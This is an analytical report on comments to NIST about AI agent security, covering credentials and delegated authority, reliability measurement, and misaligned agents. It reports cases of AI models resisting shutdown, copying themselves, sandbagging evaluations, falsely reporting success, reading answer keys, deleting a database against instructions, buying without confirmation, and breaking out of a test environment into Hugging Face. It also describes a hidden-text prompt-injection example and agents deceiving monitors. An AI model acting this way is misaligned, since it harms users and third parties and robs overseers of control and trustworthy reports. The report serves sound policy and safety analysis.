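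DRIFT, one of the defences in the table, is a rough example of what the Forum has in mind. It draws up a plan and constraints at the start, then uses a model to judge departures from them. It completed far more of the open-ended tasks than CaMeL, though still only 30%. Attackers could also try to manipulate the judging model. When Ma and colleagues let their attacker adapt, the attacker's success rate against DRIFT rose from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.9% to 9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

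## Identity, credentials and delegated authority for agents

A rule that caps an agent's payments at $300 is useful only if the payment software can identify the agent and determine whose money it may spend. Several commenters therefore wanted NIST to start with identity. The Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, made this its main point, according to a summary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. The OpenID Foundation made a fuller technical case, arguing that NIST could not answer its questions about threats, testing and deployment without asking how agents log in and get credentials, and how an investigator can trace an action to a responsible person.

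*Authentication* means checking who someone is, and *authorisation* means deciding what they may do. A *credential* is what they present as proof, such as a password or a cryptographic key. A program often uses a *token*, a piece of data that a server issues so the program can use a service without knowing the user's password.

### Agents that borrow a person's login

The OpenID Foundation's most urgent warning is that people routinely give agents their own passwords, session cookies and API keys (fixed strings of characters that a program sends with each request). Members of the foundation's working group reported that private equity firms had let AI assistants log in as partners to read email and documents about planned acquisitions, and that agents at insurance companies had decided claims while logged in as human adjusters.

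The foundation names no firms and gives no count, so these reports show that the practice exists in regulated industries but not how common it is. The harm is easier to check, because a log of which account opened a file looks the same whether the partner or the partner's assistant was using the account. If the assistant opens a file because of a malicious instruction, investigators may be unable to establish that the partner didn't open it.

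When agents use people's logins, ordinary thieves also become harder to catch. Security software often looks for thieves by comparing an account's activity with its owner's habits. That comparison stops being useful if an employee's agent opens thousands of files overnight under the employee's name. The foundation's most important recommendation is therefore that every agent have its own credentials, linked to the person or organisation it works for.

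### One purchase, from the user to the shop

Suppose a user asks a personal assistant to buy a printer for no more than $200. The assistant passes the job to a shopping agent that another company runs, and the shopping agent orders from an online shop. With the kinds of controls that the OpenID Foundation and the Better Identity Coalition recommend, the purchase might go like this:

1. The user logs in to an authorisation server, perhaps at a bank, and approves the purchase. The server checks that this is the account holder and that the request came from the assistant, which has its own cryptographic key. It issues the assistant a token for one printer, up to $200, valid for ten minutes. The assistant never receives the user's password.
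2. The assistant checks that it has reached the real shopping agent and not an impostor. It then asks the server for a narrower token, which the shopping agent can use at only one shop and which identifies the user and both agents. The shopping agent checks this token to confirm that a user authorised the job.
3. The shopping agent checks that the shop's website is genuine and places the order. The shop checks that a server it trusts signed the token, that the token covers this shop, item and price, that it is still valid, and that the agent presenting it holds the matching key.
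4. Each party logs the transaction, so an investigator can later follow the authority from the shop back to the user.

Engineers call the narrowing in step 2 *attenuation*. The OpenID Foundation wants it at every handover, because agents that pass on all of their authority can accumulate more authority than any one person should have.

Suppose the user had given the assistant their shop password, and the assistant had passed it on to the shopping agent. The shop sees an ordinary login and can't tell who or what placed the order. The $200 limit exists only in the text of the user's request, so the shop can't enforce it. The password also gives access to the order history, saved addresses and stored cards. To cut off the shopping agent, the user has to change the password, which cuts off the assistant too. If the user denies having ordered a $900 printer, the shop's log will be evidence that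 they did. A borrowed session cookie, which keeps a browser logged in, causes most of the same problems without revealing the password.

The shop might also turn away a legitimate agent. The Better Identity Coalition points out that companies built their bot-detection systems to block automation, not to recognise a program that a customer has authorised. It wants standard ways to distinguish between human customers, agents acting for them, and malicious bots. Pindrop, a voice security company that commented on a later NIST paper, raised the problem that in step 1 the server also has to know that a real person approved the purchase, since an attacker might use a synthetic imitation.

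Existing standards cover only part of this chain. OAuth, which lets one application use a person's account at another without the password, works well when a user authorises a single application. According to the OpenID Foundation, current token formats do not cleanly record a request that has passed through several agents. The foundation also found that implementations of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, authenticated only the connection, so the service at the other end could not distinguish the user from the agent or see what the agent was allowed to do.

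Payment companies have begun to build their own systems for identifying agents and verifying their authority. Taylor (2026), the founder of the certification start-up TrustMyBot, lists several in the company's comment. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, announced four days before the comment deadline, produces cryptographic proof that a person authorised a particular purchase by an agent. Visa and Google have separate protocols, and each carries information about the agent in a different form, so a shop that wanted to accept purchases from agents in general might have to support all three.

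### Expiry and revocation

Members of the OpenID Foundation's group had seen working systems that stored tokens valid for four months. A thief who copied one on its first day could use it for that whole period, compared with ten minutes at most for the printer token. The foundation wants NIST to set maximum token lifetimes and says tokens for most agent tasks should expire within minutes.

The foundation also wants companies to treat API keys as obsolete. A key usually works for anyone who has it until someone cancels it. Newer methods tie a token to a cryptographic key that the agent must prove it holds, so a copied token is useless by itself. But agent developers could not always follow this advice. The foundation said that in March 2026 most services selling access to language models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, still required API keys. A company that wanted to keep the keys away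 from its agents had to build a gateway to hold them.

Short-lived tokens don't help much against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent can request another token. For that case, the foundation recommends *revocation*, or cancelling a credential before it expires. It asks for a kill switch that immediately disables one agent without affecting the user's account or other agents.

To reject a token as soon as it is revoked, the shop must check each token with the server that issued it or receive an alert when the server cancels one. A shop that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires. Live checks take time and make every sale depend on another company's server, so a shop might reasonably skip them for a cheap printer and require them for a car.

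### The designs that companies proposed

Companies proposed different ways to provide these checks. This comparison relies largely on Wallsten and Oh Lam's brief descriptions of the filings, and partly on what some of the companies have published elsewhere. Most of the companies sell related products or services. Persona (2026), an identity verification company that answered NIST's request, acknowledges a direct interest in how agents will be identified.

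Okta wants agents to be "first-class digital identities", and Twilio uses the term "agentic identity". In both cases an agent gets its own entry in an identity system, much as an employee does. An administrator can then see what the agent did, limit its access, and remove it when the job ends. Okta (2025) was already marketing tools to manage agents this way, and Biometric Update's *AI agents everywhere all the time have firms building identity management capacity* reported that Twilio had bought the identity company Stytch. Giving each agent its own entry solves the borrowed-login problem inside a company, but does not by itself help the printer shop, which has no reason to trust an entry in a stranger's directory.

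GoDaddy's Agent Name Service addresses that gap by tying each agent to an internet domain name. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority that checks that the applicant controls the domain, then issues two certificates. GoDaddy's *Building trust at internet scale* also describes a public log designed so that nobody can change an entry undetected. The assistant could use this system to confirm that a shopping agent belongs to the company whose domain it uses. However, owning a domain is weak evidence of honesty, since a fraudster can register one that resembles a well-known shop's. Domain ownership also does not show that any user authorised the purchase.

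Cloudflare addressed authorisation more directly, asking for cryptographic proof of an agent's permissions and of where data came from. In the printer example, a signed permission could be sent with the order, and the shop could detect any change to the $200 limit. The shop would still have to decide whose signatures to accept. The proof would also show only that someone granted the permission, and the user may have clicked "approve" without reading the terms.

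HAI.AI's JACS gives each agent a lasting cryptographic identity and signs the messages between agents. By default it uses a signature method that NIST standardised in 2024 to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The shopping agent could tell from the signature that an order came from the assistant and that nobody altered it on the way. But like the authenticated messages that M3AAWG proposed, signatures do not solve the confused-deputy problem.

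Ericsson, which makes telecoms equipment, calls agents "new insiders" and would put them under zero trust, with no exemption for requests from inside the network. Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* recommends separate credentials for each agent, approval for high-impact actions, and including agents in the programmes that companies run to catch disloyal or careless staff. It also adopts "least agency", a principle from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which limits an agent's freedom to act on its own as well as its access. Of these approaches, Ericsson's deals most directly with an authorised agent that goes wrong, but it depends on someone noticing the problem. It also suits a network operator better than a shop dealing with strangers.

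A single purchase could use several of these designs. The shopping agent could have an entry in its company's directory and a domain-based name for outsiders, and could send a signed permission with each order. The main competition among the designs is over who issues the credentials and whose format becomes the default, and the outcome could give one firm a lasting advantage.

The OpenID Foundation considers deciding which issuers to trust the central problem. *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (2026) describes the most urgent risks as failures of trust rather than of technology. The foundation calls for a "trust fabric" beneath the tokens. A few widely recognised organisations, called *trust anchors*, would vouch for issuers, and those issuers would vouch for agents and tools. Software could check this chain automatically and refuse a request if any link failed. The foundation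 offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as one way to build the trust fabric.

The foundation cites signed Windows drivers, which run on more than a billion devices, and hundreds of millions of cable modems as evidence that such systems scale. These are good examples of the cryptography working, but they are less convincing on governance. Microsoft can decide which drivers Windows will load and cable operators can decide which modems join their networks, whereas nobody has comparable control over agents.

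In comments on NIST's later identity paper, SpruceID (2026), a digital credentials company, suggested that an agent's identity data should include the chain of delegation back to a legally responsible person. This rule would fit any of the designs above. The company also asked NIST to compare OAuth-style delegation with systems in which agents carry credentials that spell out their permissions. Comparing their security, scale and running costs would help NIST more than another product description.

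### Why guidelines written for people fall short

Wallsten and Oh Lam found broad agreement that SP 800-63, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines*, is the right foundation for agent identity but is incomplete. The guidelines cover how an organisation checks a person's identity, how the person logs in, and how another organisation can rely on that login. NIST published the fourth revision in July 2025.

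Some identity controls designed for people also work for agents. A thief can misuse an agent's key as easily as an employee's, and the OpenID Foundation wants agents to keep keys in secure hardware where possible. Other controls fit badly, because an agent has no passport or fingerprint to check, and logging users out after a period of inactivity does little about a program that works all night.

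The foundation says that SP 800-63B, the part of the guidelines on credentials, was written for human users and needs interpretation before anyone applies it to agents. It sees a deeper gap in existing frameworks generally, because they assume that one person is behind each login. With an agent there are at least two parties, the agent and the user, and someone has to define how their permissions combine. The Better Identity Coalition likewise wants NIST to provide guidance on verifiably linking an agent to the human who authorised it. The coalition had 22 member companies when it submitted *Comments to NIST SP 800-63-4 Digital Identity Guidelines (Second Draft)* (2024).

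Setting permissions for an agent that serves a group is harder still. The OpenID Foundation gives the example of an agent in a chat channel with twelve people who have different access rights. If only one of them may see salaries, an agent with access to everything any member may see could reveal the salaries to the other eleven. Limiting the agent to what all twelve may see would prevent it from answering the one person entitled to that information. The foundation says that current frameworks can't represent this choice.

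It is also unclear when a changed agent should count as a new one. Two agents built on the same model can behave quite differently if their developers give them different standing instructions, but an ordinary software identity may not reflect the difference. The foundation asks whether an updated agent should keep its identity or receive a new one. Issuing a new identity after every small change would be inconvenient, but keeping the old one could let a much-altered agent retain permissions that someone granted to an earlier version.

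### NIST's own work on agent identity

NIST opened a separate consultation on agent identity and authorization before its request for information had closed. The concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) describes a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds demonstrations with commercial products. NIST took comments on the paper from February 5 to April 2.

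In the paper, NIST asked many of the questions that commenters on the January notice were also raising, such as what information an agent's identity should contain, how an agent should prove that it is acting for someone, and how to apply least privilege when an agent's actions are hard to predict. NIST proposed to work with existing standards, including OAuth, MCP, SP 800-63 and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. It would eventually produce a practice guide with worked examples.

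The first project would cover only agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control. Booth and colleagues leave public-facing agents, agents used by individuals and external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later phase. The first project would therefore exclude the printer purchase and much of the "agentic commerce" that concerns the Better Identity Coalition. Starting inside organisations is sensible, but it postpones the problem that existing standards handle worst.

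NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which adapts its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, also drew a significant number of comments on agents and zero trust, NCCoE (2026) reported in May. The centre has since released a summary of the comments on the concept paper and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

On August 27, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, two of the concept paper's authors, published NIST's *Back to the Future*, an article on the agency's cybersecurity blog. They argue that companies deploying agents are repeating old identity mistakes. The article overlaps heavily with the March filings:

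| What commenters wanted | What the August article does |
|---|---|
| An end to shared logins (OpenID Foundation) | Calls sharing "a bad idea in all contexts" and says agents need their own credentials, bound to whoever operates them |
| Short-lived, narrow tokens instead of fixed keys (OpenID Foundation) | Agrees and names standards that can provide them, but sets no maximum lifetime |
| Less authority at each handover (OpenID Foundation) | Points to transaction tokens, a specification for carrying authority along a chain of people and agents |
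| A way to tell customers, their agents and malicious bots apart (Better Identity Coalition) | Says companies may struggle to tell agents from people, and that work on credentials for consumers' agents is at an early stage |
| A system for deciding which outside issuers to trust (OpenID Foundation) | Does not address it |
| Rules for agents that serve several people (OpenID Foundation) | Does not address it |
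| Scores for agents' behaviour (TrustMyBot) | Does not address it |

The overlap does not prove that the March filings changed NIST's position. Fisher and Galluzzo say they drew on comments on the concept paper and on conversations with people in the field, and several organisations took part in both consultations. The OpenID Foundation had asked for more than a blog post. It wanted authoritative guidance against credential sharing that a buyer could use to reject products built around the practice. The NCCoE plans further articles and formal publications, which could serve that purpose better.

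Fisher and Galluzzo add that consumers will go on sharing passwords unless the secure way to authorise an agent is also the easy way. They are probably right, since typing a password into a chat box takes seconds and most users will never read a security log.

### When every identity check succeeds

Suppose the shopping agent reads a product page with hidden text claiming that a bad $199 printer is the only one compatible with the user's computer, and the agent orders it. Every check succeeds, because the user is real, both agents are genuine, and the token is valid for this shop and price. The agent could also make the same purchase by mistake, without any hidden text.

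Identity controls still limit the damage. The attacker cannot spend more than $200 or use the token elsewhere, and the logs will show which agent placed the order. *AI agents are handling real money*, a post by the blockchain company Consensys about its comment to NIST, treats agents as software with delegated authority and the abuse of that authority as the main risk. The OpenID Foundation accepts that its preferred trust system does not address prompt injection, but argues that a model immune to injection would still be unsafe with excessive privileges or credentials that nobody can audit.

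Some readers raised a related objection in replies to the August article. One noted that a user grants authority at one moment, but the agent may then switch tools, find new data or delegate to another agent. Each step can be valid while the sequence as a whole departs from what the user intended. Narrow tokens reduce this risk, but somebody has to know in advance what the task will require, which is the same problem Perplexity acknowledged with hard limits.

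TrustMyBot proposes judging an agent's behaviour as well as its identity. Taylor argues that an authenticated agent acting within its permissions can still deceive other agents, misstate what its user wants, or coordinate with related agents to distort prices. TrustMyBot would have agents rate each other and would run its own tests, including placing unannounced auditor agents in live transactions. Because one owner could create many agents to praise each other, it would bar ratings between agents with common ownership and give less weight to ratings between agents that trade with each other repeatedly. The resulting score would determine how much an agent may spend.

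Taylor wants trust to fade when an agent has no recent record, and describes a weighted average of audit scores over 90 days with a half-life of 30 days. The filing does not give the full formula. In an ordinary weighted average, an audit from today would have a weight of 1 and one from 30 days ago a weight of 0.5. An agent that scored 90 today and 60 a month ago would then have

(1 × 90 + 0.5 × 60) / (1 + 0.5) = 80.

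If the agent then does nothing for 30 days, both weights halve:

(0.5 × 90 + 0.25 × 60) / (0.5 + 0.25) = 80.

The score has not changed because the weights shrink together. TrustMyBot would have to reduce the score itself over time to achieve what Taylor wants.

The evidence for the proposal is thin. Taylor reports that agents fell for persuasion and social engineering in TrustMyBot's tests but gives no figures, and the company sells the certification that such a system would require. The Box Commons, a trade association in formation, goes further in its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes that agents pass behavioural certification, linked to insurance, before anyone authorises them to act in sensitive settings.

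A good record is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle an attack it has never encountered. The shopping agent might have had an excellent score just before it bought the printer. TrustMyBot's spending ceilings would be more dependable in that case, because they cap the loss even when the score is wrong.

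## Agents that cause harm without being attacked

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. Earlier that year a *Washington Post* columnist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs for delivery, and it bought some for $31.43 without asking for the confirmation that OpenAI's safeguard required. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites both failures, neither of which required an attacker, as cases where an agent that looked capable in testing failed in use.

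Commenters who wanted NIST's guidance to cover failures that occur without an attack described two problems. Researchers at Princeton University wrote about *unreliability*, where an agent handles a task properly on one run and badly on the next. The Future of Life Institute wrote about *misalignment*, where an agent competently pursues a goal its operator does not want. Running the same task several times will usually expose an unreliable agent, but it may not expose a misaligned one, which could behave well in every test and badly afterwards.

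Both problems arise because an agent chooses its own actions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in *Agent Security RFI* that organisations using agents must trust a system's judgement as well as its execution.

### Unreliability as a security problem

Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses an airline's customer service agent as its main example. The agent receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approving it three times and denying it twice. The filing calls this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the airline's policy inconsistently, and adds that the inconsistency exposes the airline to lawsuits.

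Some arithmetic makes the security point clearer. Suppose the policy forbids the refund, and the agent has a 60% chance of approving it on each independent attempt. A customer who asks up to three times will get the money with a probability of

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936,

or about 94%. The customer needs no stolen password or hidden text, only the patience to ask again.

The filing describes three other weaknesses. Agents often cope well when a server fails but go wrong when a user rephrases a request. Most cannot identify which tasks they are likely to get wrong, so they cannot judge when to ask for help. Their mistakes range from a badly formatted answer to a deleted database, but a standard accuracy score counts each as one failure.

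Princeton University argues that SP 800-53 and the AI Risk Management Framework address adversaries but only partly address weaknesses that cause harm without an attack. It suggests borrowing from safety engineering, where internal faults are as serious a concern as sabotage. The closest match is ISO/PAS 21448, a standard for cars that covers situations in which every component works as designed and the vehicle still does something dangerous.

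The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, told NIST that agents can produce different outputs from the same inputs and can show complex behaviour that nobody programmed.

### How the study measured reliability

The filing is based on a study of 14 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and late 2025. The researchers ran benchmarks more than 500 times and scored the agents on twelve metrics. The final version of the paper covers 15 models and extends to mid-2026.

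The study used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, where it talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the final results use the remaining 26.

For each model and set of tasks, the researchers did the following:

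1. They ran every task five times with the same instructions. Where possible they set the model's "temperature", which controls deliberate randomness, to zero.
2. They repeated the tasks with five rewordings that imitated real users, including typos and abbreviations.
3. They made tools fail, giving each call a 20% chance of a fault such as a timeout.
4. They changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses while keeping the meaning.
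5. They asked the agent after each task to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.
6. They had another model, GPT-4o, read the records, look for broken rules and rate the harm.

The twelve metrics fall under four headings:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
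| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, changed formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and a combined measure of both (the Brier score) |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks no rules, and how serious the harm is when it does break one |

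If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds on five out of five attempts scores 1. One that succeeds on four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds on three, as in the refund example, scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because its outcome is the same every time.

A company can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, but it cannot plan around failures that occur on different tasks each time. Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, but report safety separately so that the average does not hide a rare disaster.

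### What the study found

The main finding was that reliability improved much less than accuracy. The final results are on the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent with 52.8% accuracy has a lower reliability score (0.73) than another with 27.6% accuracy (0.76).

The raw ranges make reliability appear to lag further behind accuracy than it does, because the lowest reliability score is already 0.69 and has less room to rise. The best accuracy score closes about 76% of the gap between the worst score and a perfect one, while the best reliability score closes about 58%.

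The results vary a great deal by dimension:

- **Consistency.** Outcome scores run from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. An agent that sometimes charges a card before checking stock will leave a different mess if something interrupts it. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.
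- **Robustness.** Most agents handled tool faults almost perfectly. Scores for reworded requests varied more, from 0.76 to 0.96.
- **Predictability.** Newer models' average confidence was closer to their success rates, but they often could not pick out their own mistakes. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 on discrimination, where 0.5 is what random guessing would achieve.
- **Safety.** The newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

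The last result fits poorly with the filing's conclusion that these failures "have not diminished with capability progress". Elsewhere, the filing says that calibration and safety have improved. The clearest progress was in reducing rule-breaking, which a security team would probably care about more than whether an agent takes its steps in the same order.

The evidence behind the March filing also had two faults, which the researchers later disclosed and fixed. The formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task without a unanimous result, so four successes out of five scored no better than three. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a plain-language account of the draft, reported a range of 30% to 75%. The corrected range is noticeably better, although the later figures also include newer models.

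The second fault was that agents could find the answers to GAIA. Some had access to a folder containing the answer key, and others found copies of the test online. The researchers blocked access to both and added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two new Gemini models. Princeton University reports that the overall trend held, and that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers published the corrections, and the later figures are better to quote than the March ones.

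The study also used one kind of scaffolding for each set of tasks, and a different one might produce different results. GPT-4o's safety judgements can be wrong. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in products that use a higher setting.

### Evidence from newer models

Tests of later models also found that capability and consistency can diverge. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), published in November, had agents attempt difficult engineering tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with five runs per task:

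| Model | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved on all five runs | Share of runs with full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 | 23.4% |

Opus 5.5 solved more tasks at least once than GPT-6 Astra, but it solved only 19% of those tasks on all five runs, compared with 42% for Astra. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best might therefore choose Opus 5.5, while a company that gets only one attempt might prefer Astra. The tasks were deliberately hard, and most runs by both models earned partial credit, so the figures are weak evidence about routine work.

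Agents also report success when they have failed. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study of ten models running in Claude Code, a popular coding agent. Three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. The models were older than the best available when the review appeared in September. If newer models do the same, a supervisor who reads only the closing message will miss most failures.

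*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, suggests the four dimensions of Princeton's framework as one possible template for testing agents before deployment.

### How small errors add up

An agent can look dependable at each step and still fail often over a whole task. If it succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through 20 steps without an error is

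0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one task in five goes wrong. The effect grows quickly with length:

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | below 0.01% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99.98% | 99.9% |

Real agents do not follow this table exactly. An agent may notice an error and fix it, which raises the success rate, or build on the error and make later steps worse. Errors can also cluster, and if they all fell in the same few runs, many more than 82% of runs would finish without one.

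Clustered errors are more of a problem when one agent checks another. If two agents each miss 1% of errors independently, both miss the same error only 0.01% of the time. But *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, the second agent misses everything the first one missed, and the check adds nothing. The paper also cites evidence that unauthorised actions increased in some systems as agents passed work down a longer chain, even when more of the work got done.

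Princeton University says that autonomous agents will probably need "three to five nines" of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%) in critical infrastructure, or wherever failure could be catastrophic for public safety. It says no current agent comes close. At an airline handling 10,000 refund requests a day, 99% reliability would mean 100 errors a day, 99.9% would mean ten, and 99.999% would mean one every ten days.

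The filing does not derive the range, and its use of "reliability" is confusing. In their plain-language account, Rabanser and colleagues give the same numbers as the *accuracy* at which unpredictable failures would stop mattering much. That makes more sense, because the study's reliability score averages unlike measures. A score of 0.87 does not mean that an agent works 87% of the time, so it cannot be compared with three nines (99.9%).

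The right threshold also depends on how much harm an error would do. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which is far stricter than 99.999% reliability. An agent that drafts emails for a person to approve could be useful at 90%.

Rabanser and colleagues note that agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years if the current trend continued in a straight line. They don't think it will, because they expect the move from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as the move from 90% to 99%. That pattern is common in engineering, but they list this expectation among the ways they could be wrong.

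### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

The Future of Life Institute was worried about agents that deliberately pursue goals nobody gave them. In the institute's filing, *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) calls such an agent a *synthetic insider threat*, by analogy with an employee who has a valid badge and bad intentions.

The argument starts with the legitimate permissions a company gives the agent, which mean that defences against outsiders don't apply. The agent can then collect data and credentials through actions that are each permitted, so no single step sets off an alarm. Colleagues might notice a human co-worker becoming secretive, but an agent has no social life where such a change would show. An agent that can navigate a complicated organisation can also, in principle, work out how the organisation monitors it. Mallah argues that these are the same ability, so a company can't remove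 the danger without making the agent less useful.

Mallah cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, and other tests in which models copied themselves to avoid termination or deliberately did badly on evaluations of their abilities. Mallah says NIST should treat such behaviour as the baseline.

These results justify taking the problem seriously, but they only partly support the insider scenario. They come from structured tests of models that were already old by the end of 2026. The filing leaves out what o3 had been told about shutting down, which could greatly affect the result. None of the tests shows a deployed agent secretly collecting credentials over several months. The argument that an agent could evade monitoring is stronger than the argument that it would have a reason to.

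Mallah's claim is also hard to disprove, because an agent that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. The filing proposes observing agents covertly for long periods under realistic conditions. This would help, though a capable enough agent might recognise that too.

As companies hand more work to agents, the filing warns, their staff gradually lose the skill to do it themselves or to notice when it goes wrong. This can happen even if the agents have no bad goals. For example, an insurer whose agents had decided claims for five years might still have the authority to switch them off but too few trained adjusters to process the claims. Mallah says researchers have observed this pattern in industrial automation and that companies are adopting agents faster than they adopted earlier machines.

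The filing also warns that agents can cause harm as a group even when each one seems harmless. Its example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents created a "religion", hired people outside normal channels and produced new malware. According to Mallah, nobody had designed the agents to do this, and monitoring each one separately would not have revealed it.

Mallah's proposed remedies are similar to Perplexity's. Mallah recommends relying first on deterministic limits and using AI monitors only as a supplement, because an agent that can deceive people may also be able to deceive another model. Mallah also asks NIST to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has verified them. Deterministic limits would constrain an erratic or misaligned agent as well as a hijacked one.

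### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, four months after the comment period closed, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an AI model-sharing platform that had submitted a comment to NIST. Pan and colleagues discuss several such evaluations from 2026 and treat them as more than model errors. In their account, agents kept acting beyond the environment meant to contain them and affected real systems without authorisation. The cases also exposed weak oversight of the evaluations.

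Repeating a task and comparing the outcomes, as Princeton did, might not reveal this kind of failure. The case is closer to Mallah's concern about agents that act against their operator's wishes, but a break-in alone does not show what goal the agents were pursuing.

The agents worked under very different conditions from an office agent that books travel, which limits the comparison with ordinary business use. They were being tested on their hacking skills, so attacking computers was part of the exercise, although attacking Hugging Face was not. Pan and colleagues also note that such evaluations took place with ordinary safeguards reduced or switched off. Still, the agents harmed a real company, which did not happen in any of the results in Princeton's study or Mallah's filing.

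### Behavioural safety as a separate field

The Box Commons went further than either group and called for behavioural safety to be a field of its own. It proposed three layers. The first is the infrastructure security that NIST already covers, such as access controls and defences against prompt injection. The second is controls on behaviour, such as detecting a user in crisis and handing the conversation to a person. In the third, outside bodies would certify the other two.

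The comment relies more on lawsuits and insurance than on experiments. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product whose design could be defective. *Gavalas v. Google*, filed two days before the comment, alleges that the Gemini model failed to respond to a user's suicidal statements. Both complaints are about the behavior of a system that nobody had broken into.

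The filing also says that in January 2026 the insurance standards body Verisk began offering insurers standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The filing estimates that about 95% of insurers are adopting it. Specialist insurers want to cover the excluded risks but have no agreed way to measure how safely an agent behaves.

This is good evidence that AI systems can do serious harm without a security breach, but weaker support for covering such harm in NIST's agent guidance. The two lawsuits concern conversations, and NIST had excluded ordinary chatbots from its request. One district court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the claims in *Gavalas* were only allegations. An insurance exclusion shows that insurers find a risk hard to price, which could be true whether or not it counts as a security problem.

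### Whether these failures count as security

The argument against a broad definition is that it turns every defect into a security problem. Security teams look for adversaries and fix the weaknesses an adversary could use. Quality engineers reduce errors, and safety specialists prevent injuries. These three kinds of work require different skills and methods, and a security standard that tried to cover them all might become too vague to use. It could also make reports of real attacks harder to find among reports of ordinary mistakes.

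The Box Commons inadvertently supports this side by calling infrastructure security and behavioural safety "orthogonal" in its filing, meaning that a system can do well on one and badly on the other. If that is true, it is reasonable to argue that different people should write separate standards for the two.

Some later work does separate them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each agent that a bank deploys. The record would cover how much the agent may do alone, where it may work, which actions it may take and how it is contained, with evidence that it stays within those bounds. It would not assess whether cybersecurity is adequate, though the draft says the same evidence may inform a security review.

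NIST had already taken a position between the two extremes. Its third class of risk needs no attacker, but it does need a particular kind of harm: a threat to "confidentiality, availability, or integrity", which means keeping data secret, accessible and correct. Applied to the cases above, it gives fairly clear results:

| Case | Harm | In NIST's third class? |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Data lost | Yes |
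| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Unauthorised access to another company's systems | Yes |
| An airline agent approves a forbidden refund | A payment and a record that should not exist | Probably |
| An airline agent wrongly denies a refund | An unhappy customer, with the data intact | Probably not |
| A research agent gives a wrong answer | Nothing changed outside the agent | No |
| A companion chatbot worsens a user's crisis | Injury to a person, but no threat to data or systems | No |

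Consensys, which sees the abuse of delegated authority as the key risk, would set a different boundary from NIST's. Its approach better fits Operator's unauthorised egg purchase, since the agent spent money without permission but damaged no data.

Attackers could also later exploit some failures that occur without an attack. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller volunteers a booking number. The caller is the real customer, so no harm results, but anyone who guesses a booking number could use the same shortcut. A security team would want to know about the flaw before that happened, but it would stay in place if the definition of a security problem required an attacker.

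NIST's test therefore supports Princeton's basic claim but limits which evidence applies. GAIA mostly measures whether an agent answers questions correctly, and a wrong answer usually falls outside the third class. τ-bench fits that class much better, because its agents change bookings and move money. Reliability barely improved on GAIA but improved moderately on τ-bench, so the filing's most alarming-sounding finding comes mainly from the tasks least connected to security.

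## Human approval and the undoing of agents' actions

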